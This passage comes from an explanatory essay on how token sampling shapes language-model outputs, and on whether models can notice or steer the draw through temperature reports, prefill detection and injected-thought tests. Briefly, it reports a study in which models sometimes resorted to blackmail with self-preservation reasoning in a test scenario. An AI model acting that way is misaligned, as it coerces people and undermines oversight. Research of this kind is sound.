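$$(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) \approx 0.70$$

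Meta's Llama-3.1-8B showed a gap of 0.575. The timing supports the same conclusion. A probe for the answer scored 18%, no better than guessing, sixteen tokens before Qwen's conclusion first gave the answer. It scored 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

A low score could mean the probe was too weak to find a decision that was there. To check, Han and colleagues added a known signal for the right answer to the network's activity. With the signal at full strength, the probe found the answer 97.5% of the time. It scored 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at a thirtieth, still above the 22.1% it had scored on the real activity. So if the network held the answer in that form, the signal was very weak. The network could have held the answer in a form this probe isn't designed to detect.

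In another experiment, the researchers replaced the activity just before one name with the activity from just before a different name. The next name changed to match in 70% of cases, but the final answer almost never changed. This result, which they call exploratory, fits the idea that a name can come up in the reasoning without being a step towards the choice.

Their follow-up found the opposite. With Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode on the MMLU exam, the probe for the final answer beat the baseline by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next option beat it by only 23. The probe could predict the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option by letter. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own wrong answer 80% of the time, so it was predicting the model's answer rather than the correct one.

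Han and colleagues can't say why the order reversed, because the model, the questions, the positions and the probe all changed at once. They tried a matched comparison, but the probes for the next name failed to train on the puzzles. Their attempt to steer the final answer failed their own check. All the models had eight billion weights or fewer.

One possible reason is the kind of question, though none of these experiments tested this. Llama did about as well as guessing on the puzzles when it had to reply at once, and got 51% right when it could reason first. If a network can't solve a problem in one pass, a probe has no answer to find at the start. But a network may be able to answer an exam question from what it learned in training, or identify immediately that a request needs a weather service. In such cases the choice could come before the text, and the reasoning would mostly confirm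 it.

### Draws that change the outcome

Probes look for a choice inside the network. Researchers can also look for it by rerunning the model from different points in the same reply and counting the final answers. Eric Bigelow and colleagues did this in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), drawing many new continuations at each token of a reply. The mix of answers hardly changed at most tokens, but at a few, which they called forking tokens, picking a different token led to a very different mix. Some forking tokens were only punctuation marks.

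The method gives a way to measure how much each draw contributes. Let $p_t$ be the share of continuations that end in a given outcome once the first $t$ tokens are in place. At the start it is some number $p_0$, and at the end it is 1 or 0. A draw can move it up or down, but the average over all possible picks stays where it was, because $p_{t-1}$ is just the average of the values that $p_t$ might take. It follows that the total variation between runs splits exactly into one part for each draw:

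$$p_0(1-p_0) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(p_t - p_{t-1})^2\big]$$

Take the customer who wants a refund for a kettle, where the system refuses in 32% of runs. The total is 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.218. In 30% of runs the reasoning mentions the expired warranty, and the chance of refusal jumps from 0.32 to 0.95. In the rest it falls to 0.05. That contributes

$$0.3 \times 0.63^2 + 0.7 \times 0.27^2 = 0.170$$

The final draw, between refusing and not refusing, contributes the remaining 0.048, or 22% of the variation between runs. The draws that bring up the warranty or miss it account for the other 78%. The network sets the 0.32 and the sizes of the jumps, but apart from rounding, every difference between runs comes from a draw.

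Some sentences that sound decisive have little effect on the outcome. *Thought Branches*, a 2025 study by Uzay Macar and colleagues, redrew individual sentences in the reasoning of models that sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test scenario. Redrawing sentences about self-preservation did little to change whether the blackmail happened. Removing a sentence that stated a plan had a large effect if the plan stayed out, but the model tended to write the same plan again a little later. When that happens, a single draw matters less than it seems, because the rest of the context keeps leading the network back to the same plan.

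More recent work looks for the point at which the outcome stops changing. According to Han and colleagues, the 2026 study *Beyond the commitment boundary* found a sharp boundary in the reasoning and could detect it from the network's activity, so a program could stop the reasoning there. On this view, the choice happens partway through the reasoning, after some draws and before others, and the text after the boundary has little effect on it.

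A draw can also pick an answer that the network ranked lower. Shkolnikov gave his two models a record, such as an equipment log with seven warnings, and asked whether it contained more than five. He noted which answer the network ranked higher before the sampler picked one. The usual trimming of unlikely options removed the false answer from most cases but left it possible in 123 of 480 for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases about one reply in five was false, and some replies were false even when the network ranked the true answer first. He then replaced the sampler with a random selector that had no access to the record. It returned the false answer about 53% of the time, so a reader who saw only the replies could think either system was lying.

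Such a false reply is possible only if the trimming leaves it in. With a stricter top-p, the same network would never give it. So the sampler's designer partly determines which choices the draw can make, even though the sampler has no preference between them.

### What the model would have said

The refund system refused one customer. Would it have refused if she had written more politely? Running the polite version many times gives the probability of a refusal, which is usually what people need to know. To find out what would have happened in her particular run, one would have to change the message and keep the random numbers the same.

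The same random number can select different tokens in different samplers. Suppose the network gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random number is 0.6. If the sampler lays the tokens out in the order A, B, C, then B covers the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8, so the sampler picks B. If the order is A, C, B, then C covers the stretch from 0.5 to 0.7, so it picks C. Both samplers pick each token at the correct rate over many draws. The network doesn't specify an order, so it doesn't determine which token 0.6 selects.

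Laying tokens end to end also caused the odd result in the Australian example, where removing Melbourne changed the pick even though the number didn't point to Melbourne.

The Gumbel-max method avoids both problems by giving each token a random number of its own, $u_i$, between 0 and 1. The program computes

$$g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

and picks the token with the largest value of $\ln p_i + g_i$. To see why this gives the right probabilities, note that the largest total belongs to the token with the smallest value of $-\ln(u_i)/p_i$. This number behaves like the arrival time of a runner who is equally likely to arrive at any moment, at a rate of $p_i$. When several such runners race, the chance that a given one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The probabilities add up to 1, so the chance is $p_i$.

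| Token | Probability | Its own random number | Arrival time | $\ln p_i + g_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.41 | −0.88 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.47 | −1.24 |

B arrives first, so the method picks it. Reordering the rows changes nothing, because each number stays with its token. Removing A or C changes nothing either, because B still arrives before whatever is left. More generally, if a change of prompt raises B's probability by at least as large a factor as A's, a run that gave B can't switch to A. Statisticians call this property counterfactual stability. Most people would want it from an answer about what would have happened, because a change that favours B over A shouldn't change the result from B to A.

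It is still a convention. Suppose a new prompt changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. We can take only the runs in which the old prompt gave B and see what the same random numbers give under the new prompt.

| Sampler | Still B | C instead |
|---|---|---|
| One number, order A, B, C | 0% | 100% |
| One number, order B, A, C | 100% | 0% |
| Gumbel-max | 77% | 23% |

The Gumbel-max figure comes from the chance that B wins both races with the same random numbers:

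$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{0.5}{0.3} + \frac{0.5}{0.3}} = 0.231$$

Dividing by the 0.3 chance that B wins under the old prompt gives 0.77. The two fractions compare B with each rival under whichever prompt makes that rival more likely relative to B.

All three samplers produce B in 30% of runs under either prompt, so the frequencies would never show which row of the table was right, however many replies someone collected. If a company runs Gumbel-max and records its random numbers, there is a true answer for its system, but another company with the same weights and a different sampler would have a different true answer. An engineer can still use the method to compare two prompts, because it changes few outputs that the prompts give no reason to change.

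Longer replies add a further difficulty because each random number belongs to a position in the text, such as the twentieth token. If the polite message leads to a reply with one extra word near the start, each later number applies to a different point in the sentence. So even with a record of every number, "the same luck" means little after the first token that differs.

The sampler's conventions matter less as the network puts more probability on one option. If B has probability $p$ under one prompt and $p'$ under another, then with any sampler, reusing the same random numbers gives B both times in at least $p + p' - 1$ of all runs. With 0.3 and 0.3 the bound is below zero, so it rules out nothing in the table. With 0.99 and 0.99 it is 0.98. What the model would have said under the other prompt is therefore nearly independent of the sampler only when the network has almost settled the choice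 before the draw.

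## Can the network notice or steer the draw?

When the network leaves a choice open, the draw helps determine it. Whether that makes the sampler part of what thinks depends partly on how well the network can keep track of the sampler. People count their hands as their own partly because they can feel what their hands are doing and correct them mid-movement. If a network could detect what the sampler does and adjust to it, that would give some support to the view that the network and the draw think together. But the support would be limited, because a driver also monitors and adjusts a car without the car becoming part of the driver.

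The network receives only the picked token from the draw, so it can notice only what it can infer from the tokens. It can influence the draw only through the logits.

### Guessing the temperature

Temperature is convenient to test because an experimenter can change it and leave everything else the same. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 about its temperature, which users could set anywhere from 0 to 2. When they simply asked for an estimate, the model mostly replied that it had no such setting, and some replies confused temperature with body temperature.

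Comșa and Shanahan got further by having Gemini write a sentence about elephants, reflect on it and finish with HIGH or LOW as a guess at its own temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called the sentence simple and factual, and finished with LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and finished with HIGH. Gemini answered wrongly in some other runs. They didn't measure how many, because their question was what should count as introspection, the ability to observe one's own internal states.

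Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. The elephant test can meet this standard because the temperature shaped the sentence, the model reasoned about the sentence, and the reasoning led to the answer. In another of their tests, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times. This report fails the standard because no such process took place, and the description probably just imitates how human writers talk about their work. Comșa and Shanahan therefore accept only the temperature report as introspection, of a minimal kind and presumably without conscious experience.

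Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this standard is too low. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person reads it and says they have a fever, the report is accurate and the fever caused it, but it isn't introspection, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. For Song and colleagues, introspection requires a process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

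They also tested how accurate the temperature reports are. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one or simply a sentence. Each model wrote 567 sentences, three for each combination of prompt, creature and temperature, with temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual one, whatever the real setting was. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

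In a second study, Song and colleagues kept only the sentences generated at temperatures of 0.5 or below or 1.5 or above, and had all four models judge them. Models that had just written a sentence did no better than other models that saw only the sentence and the type of request. Neither group did better than guessing.

These results weaken the case for temperature reports under both definitions, because even the looser one requires accuracy. However, the four models do not include Gemini Pro 1.0, which Comșa and Shanahan used and which was no longer available. They had chosen it because its text varied more with temperature than Gemini Pro 1.5's did. A network that puts nearly all its probability on one token writes much the same text at temperature 0.5 as at 1.5, so the text contains little evidence of the setting.

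The temperature is a setting of the sampler, so a network that works it out from the text has gained self-knowledge only if the self includes the sampler. If the network alone does the thinking, it has learned something about its surroundings, as a person might infer from smudged handwriting that the paper was damp.

### The trace that a draw leaves

Song and colleagues' third party sees only the words. The network also computed a probability for every candidate at every step, and the words and probabilities together would be enough to work out the temperature.

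In the Australian example, Sydney has a probability of 0.117 at temperature 0.5 and 0.307 at temperature 2. If the sampler picks Sydney, the odds in favour of the higher setting go up by a factor of 2.62. Melbourne multiplies them by 11.7, and Canberra by 0.584, which lowers them. Suppose a reply contains ten choices with these same three logits, and the sampler took the leading token five times, the second token three times and the third twice. Starting from even odds, the odds in favour of temperature 2 are then

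$$0.584^5 \times 2.62^3 \times 11.7^2 \approx 170$$

to one. An outsider would need the weights to do this and would have to run the whole text through the network again, while the network already has the results in store. A temperature report made in this way would come much closer to meeting Song and colleagues' definition, but the reports they collected show no sign of it.

A network could get the same information by tracking surprise, another name for the log loss on a single token. In the Australian example, the surprise is 0.41 for Canberra, 1.41 for Sydney and 2.41 for Melbourne. A distribution's entropy, the measure of spread used in semantic entropy, is the average surprise of tokens drawn from it, which is 0.83 in this example.

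| Sampler's temperature | Average surprise of the token picked | Entropy of the network's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.83 |

At a low temperature the tokens are less surprising than the network's probabilities imply, and at a high temperature they are more surprising.

G. and Lindsey (2026) report in *From Simulation to Enaction* that networks do respond to this difference. They had the version of Llama 3.1 70B without chat training continue passages of web text at several temperatures. At temperature 1, the entropy of the network's distributions stayed roughly level as the text went on. It fell at lower temperatures and rose at a high temperature.

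To measure the effect of a single draw, they took a fixed context, appended one candidate token at a time from different places in the network's ranking, and recorded the entropy of the next distribution. The results roughly followed

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

where $H$ is the entropy before the draw, $S$ is the surprise of the appended token, $\Delta H$ is the change in entropy at the next step, and $a$ and $\beta$ are constants. With an invented value of 0.2 for $a$ and zero for $\beta$, the next distribution would be about 14% more spread out after Sydney and about 10% less after Canberra.

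The measured $a$ was similar in web text and chat, with and without chat training. $\beta$ was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in chat, so in chat the entropy tended to fall even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. G. and Lindsey also found activity in the network that tracks surprise, and altered it over the first 40 layers. Pushing this activity towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next distribution, and pushing it towards low surprise reduced it.

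So the network registers something about each token the sampler picks, and the temperature affects how the network continues, but neither requires it to represent a sampler. Unpredictable text tends to stay unpredictable, and pretraining rewards a network for learning that. A model can also recover when a fault in the picking step inserts a strange word, as Claude often did, because the network only has to treat the word as out of place. The results are therefore compatible with Branwen's view that nothing in a network corresponds to the thought that it is producing a token at some temperature.

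### "Did you mean to say that?"

A network might detect that a word is surprising without recognising whether the word was its own. Keshet thinks responsibility requires an agent to regard its actions as its own. Researchers can test a crude version of this requirement by inserting words that a model didn't generate into its output.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. The program then entered a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. Lindsey next asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. Models typically called it an accident.

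The network could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely reply, or by comparing "bread" with what it had been about to say, which it had already computed and stored. To find out which, Lindsey left the text alone and altered the stored activity. Lindsey took the network's activity just before it replied to "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for 100 other words, and added the resulting pattern while the network processed the sentence, before the placed word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 then became less likely to call "bread" an accident, and sometimes made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

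The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word had no comparable effect, and neither did adding the right pattern only after the placed word, while the network processed the question about it. This is good evidence that the answer depends partly on the stored intention. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many older Claude models. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads could compare the word that appeared, represented by the query, with the word the network had been likely to produce, represented by the key.

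The often-quoted success rate of about 20% comes from a different test in the same study, in which Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activity and asked whether it noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about a fifth of trials, and almost never reported one when nothing had been injected.

The network receives the same input whether a word was drawn by the sampler or placed in the text by someone else, so no check inside the network can detect the draw itself. Such a check can only measure how well a word fits what the network was about to produce. It would therefore accept a placed word that the network favoured and reject a very unlikely word that the sampler drew.

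In the customer-service example, the draw leads the model to deny the request in one run in fifty, although the network gives a higher probability to looking up the order. If asked afterwards whether it meant to deny the request, a model with a working check might say it was an accident. That would describe the network well, but it would be a strange description of the whole system, which denied the request without any interference.

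### Comparing the answer with the plan

G. and Lindsey did a similar experiment on an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it a prompt such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and started its answer with "Haggis is". The model had to finish the answer and then report whether someone else had written the beginning. In five subject areas where short insertions reliably triggered detection, it assigned a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 to someone else having written the beginning.

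Next, they replaced the stored keys and values for the user's message with those from a prompt that asked for haggis by name. The text stayed the same, but the stored plan now matched the inserted opening. The probability of the verdict fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The opposite replacement made the model disown an opening it had written itself. This worked in all eight areas tested, though in three only with the right timing.

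The replacement had the same effect when the researchers made it after the answer was finished, just as the model began to assess that answer. The model therefore seems to make the comparison when a question calls for it, not when each token arrives. The verdict did not depend on the signal for surprise. The part of the change along the directions for surprise and entropy had no effect when G. and Lindsey applied it alone, and the rest reproduced the whole effect.

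This supports the loop view a little more strongly than the temperature tests do. The running system can compare what came out with what the network had planned, using stored results that an outside reader of the text doesn't have. But this works only when the network had already settled on a topic or a word. In the case of the penguin and the dolphin, it had no plan to compare the draw with.

Tests on more recent models show that the ability is patchy. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept those on which a model always gave the same answer. They inserted text arguing for the other option as part of the model's reasoning, as the start of its answer or as an earlier reply, and asked whether the model had written its own side of the conversation. Claude Opus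 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on the type, and none of the untouched replies. The strongest prompting raised Opus 4.5's rate for inserted reasoning to 95%, though warning models about insertions also increased false alarms.

The ability to flag an insertion was largely unrelated to the ability to resist it, with a correlation of only 0.08 across all the models. Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in about half of the cases with inserted reasoning, often without reporting anything foreign. When it flagged the start of an answer as inserted, it mostly still went along with the inserted preference.

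Much of the detection relies on style. Anthropic's models flagged inserted reasoning far more often when another model had rephrased it, and they flagged insertions less often when these imitated a model's own replies. In recorded coding sessions, Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the test software had added by accident. Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything in those sessions, including most of its own successful work. The models almost never remarked that an earlier reply wasn't theirs when the researchers only asked them to continue a conversation.

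Style does little to help the network notice a single draw. Several sentences contain many clues about who wrote them, but one token from the network's own candidates has little to distinguish it except its probability.

### Noticing something odd

Critics doubt that even the successful tests show introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) repeated the injected-thought test and added trials that used the wording of the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without directly altering the network's activity. Four open models frequently reported an injection in these trials too, even when the instructions told them to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports depend on whether something is unusual, not on whether someone has tampered with the network.

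They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone, and the system must represent facts about those states, such as "my normal activity was altered". Accurate reports don't show that a system meets the second condition. For example, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal quantity exceeds a threshold could detect tampering very reliably without representing the fact that its activations were altered.

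Lindsey's criteria are similar, and Lindsey accepts that the study doesn't directly demonstrate the second condition. The criteria also require an internal state to influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written, which excludes Gemini's temperature reports.

Attempts to repeat the injected-thought result have had mixed success. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports the effect in an open Qwen model with 32 billion weights. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which light extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5% without false alarms. A forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports a failure on a much larger open model but tested only two concepts. Another post, *Introspection or entropy*, tested 14 open models and traced the shifts in their answers to how confident each model already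 was in "yes" or "no".

All of these tests altered the network's activity, which a sampler never does. But Singh and colleagues' conclusion fits the draw even better than it fits injected thoughts. An injected thought at least makes something inside the network differ from a normal run, whereas with an unlikely token, the only evidence available to the network is the token's oddness.

### Setting the spread

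The network has more influence over the draw than information about it, because its logits determine the probabilities. Multiplying every logit by the same number $c$ has the same effect as dividing the temperature by $c$:

$$\frac{c\,z_i}{T} = \frac{z_i}{T/c}$$

Doubling the Australian logits to 4, 2 and 0 and running the sampler at temperature 2 gives the original probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A network with advance information about the temperature could therefore cancel it out by scaling its logits to match.

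The network can also change the spread without favouring any token. Before computing the logits, a transformer rescales its final vector to a standard size, a step called normalisation. In 2024, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues described confidence-regulating neurons, units in the network's last layers that use this step. They add to the final vector in directions that hardly line up with any token's vector, so they have little direct effect on the logits. But they lengthen the vector, so normalisation shrinks the rest of it.

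Suppose the part of the vector that affects the tokens has length 3. In simplified form, normalisation divides the vector by its length, which leaves this part at 1. If neurons add a part of length 4 at right angles to it, the total length becomes 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², and normalisation shrinks the first part to 3/5. With no constants in the formula, every logit falls to 60% of its value, as if the temperature had risen from 1 to 1.67. Canberra's probability drops from 0.67 to 0.54, and the order of the tokens stays the same.

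These neurons act as an internal temperature control, but their existence doesn't show that a network adjusts it to suit the sampler. G. and Lindsey's work on surprise comes closer to showing this, because there the spread depends on what the sampler picked. The most noticeable effect they found, however, was that when the chat-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B wrote its own replies, the median entropy of its distributions was 0.02, about what you would get if one token had a 99.7% probability and there was a single alternative. On web text the median was 1.74, comparable to a choice among nearly six equally likely tokens. Even at temperature 2, the sampler would pick the 99.7% token about 95% of the time.

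G. and Lindsey had five chat models process their own and each other's answers to the same 20 questions, and each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. The difference was 0.1 to 0.4 among models of about 70 billion weights and almost zero among models of about two billion. The version of Llama without chat training did not have lower entropy on its own text.

One possible explanation is that a system whose output becomes its next input does better if it keeps random noise out. G. and Lindsey suggest something like this, which would make the low entropy a kind of defence against the draw. Their data count against part of it. In OLMo-3 32B, an open model with saved versions from each stage of training, the advantage first appeared after fine-tuning on example replies, and only when the text was in the assistant's part of the conversation. Further training on pairs of better and worse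 replies extended it to other text. Neither stage trains the network on its own fresh draws, so practice with the sampler didn't cause these changes. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, widened the gap modestly.

### A coin flip on request

Low entropy keeps the draw from affecting the result, but some requests need the draw. Someone who asks a model to flip a coin wants the network to leave the outcome open. Simmons describes an invented network that gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49, so greedy decoding gives heads every time. Simmons uses total variation distance to measure how far the results are from a fair coin. For two outcomes, this is the difference between the share of heads and one half. In a simulation, it was 0.500 with greedy decoding and about 0.011 when the sampler drew from the top two tokens.

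Anyone who judged the network by its greedy answers would think it was certain of heads. That certainty is an illusion, like Cui and Yu's false prior, because the decoding procedure produces it. Settings between the two extremes have intermediate effects.

| Sampler setting | Share of heads when the network gives heads 0.51 |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 51% |
| Temperature 0.1 | 60% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 98% |
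| Greedy decoding | 100% |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.5 | 100% |

The last row follows from how top-p works. "Heads" alone already reaches a total of 0.5, so the sampler drops "Tails".

A network doesn't need the temperature to produce a fair coin flip, because equal logits give equal probabilities at any setting. A weighted coin is harder because its probabilities change with temperature. If a user asks for 60% heads and the network gives "Heads" a probability of 0.6 before temperature scaling, the share of heads is 60% at temperature 1, 69% at 0.5 and 55% at 2. To produce 60% heads at every temperature, the network would have to detect the temperature and scale its logits to match. Song and colleagues' results suggest that models can't even distinguish a low temperature from a high one.

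Real models can favour one answer much more strongly than Simmons's invented one does, as a version of GPT-4o favoured 7 in Huang and colleagues' number game. Simmons also considers a network that gives "Heads" a 90% probability. Drawing from the top two tokens can't make that coin fair, and raising the temperature to 2 only brings heads down to 75%.

A chain of thought could do better by using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann. The model writes two flips. It answers heads if they are heads then tails, answers tails if they are tails then heads, and starts again if they match. If each flip has a 0.9 probability of heads, each of the two useful pairs has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the answer is exactly fair, after about 11 flips on average. It stays fair at any temperature above zero, because temperature changes the probability of both pairs equally. The method fails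 if the network's probability for the second flip depends on the first, which is a risk because the first flip is in its context.

If it worked, this would be the clearest case of a network using the draw. The task would need both the rule supplied by the network and the variation supplied by the sampler. The network still wouldn't control any particular draw. A model that can run code could also get the same result by calling a random number function instead of using the sampler's randomness.

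### Who sets the temperature

If a sampler's settings never changed, training could shape the logits to suit them, so the network could adapt to the sampler without ever noticing it. Whether the settings stay fixed depends on who controls them. All four models that Song and colleagues tested in June 2025 accepted any temperature from 0 to 2. But Luo and colleagues couldn't set the temperature to zero on some reasoning models, and Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject all non-default sampling settings.

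If a company fixes the sampling settings and trains the model with the same sampler, a probability of 0.6 in the network could come to correspond to 60% of replies. The network would then fit its sampler more closely than one that has to work at any temperature a user chooses. That fit could be lost if the company later changed the sampler, as Anthropic did when it lowered its default top-p in 2025. Fixed settings also make the fit harder to study, because outside researchers can no longer change the temperature and test whether the model detects the change.
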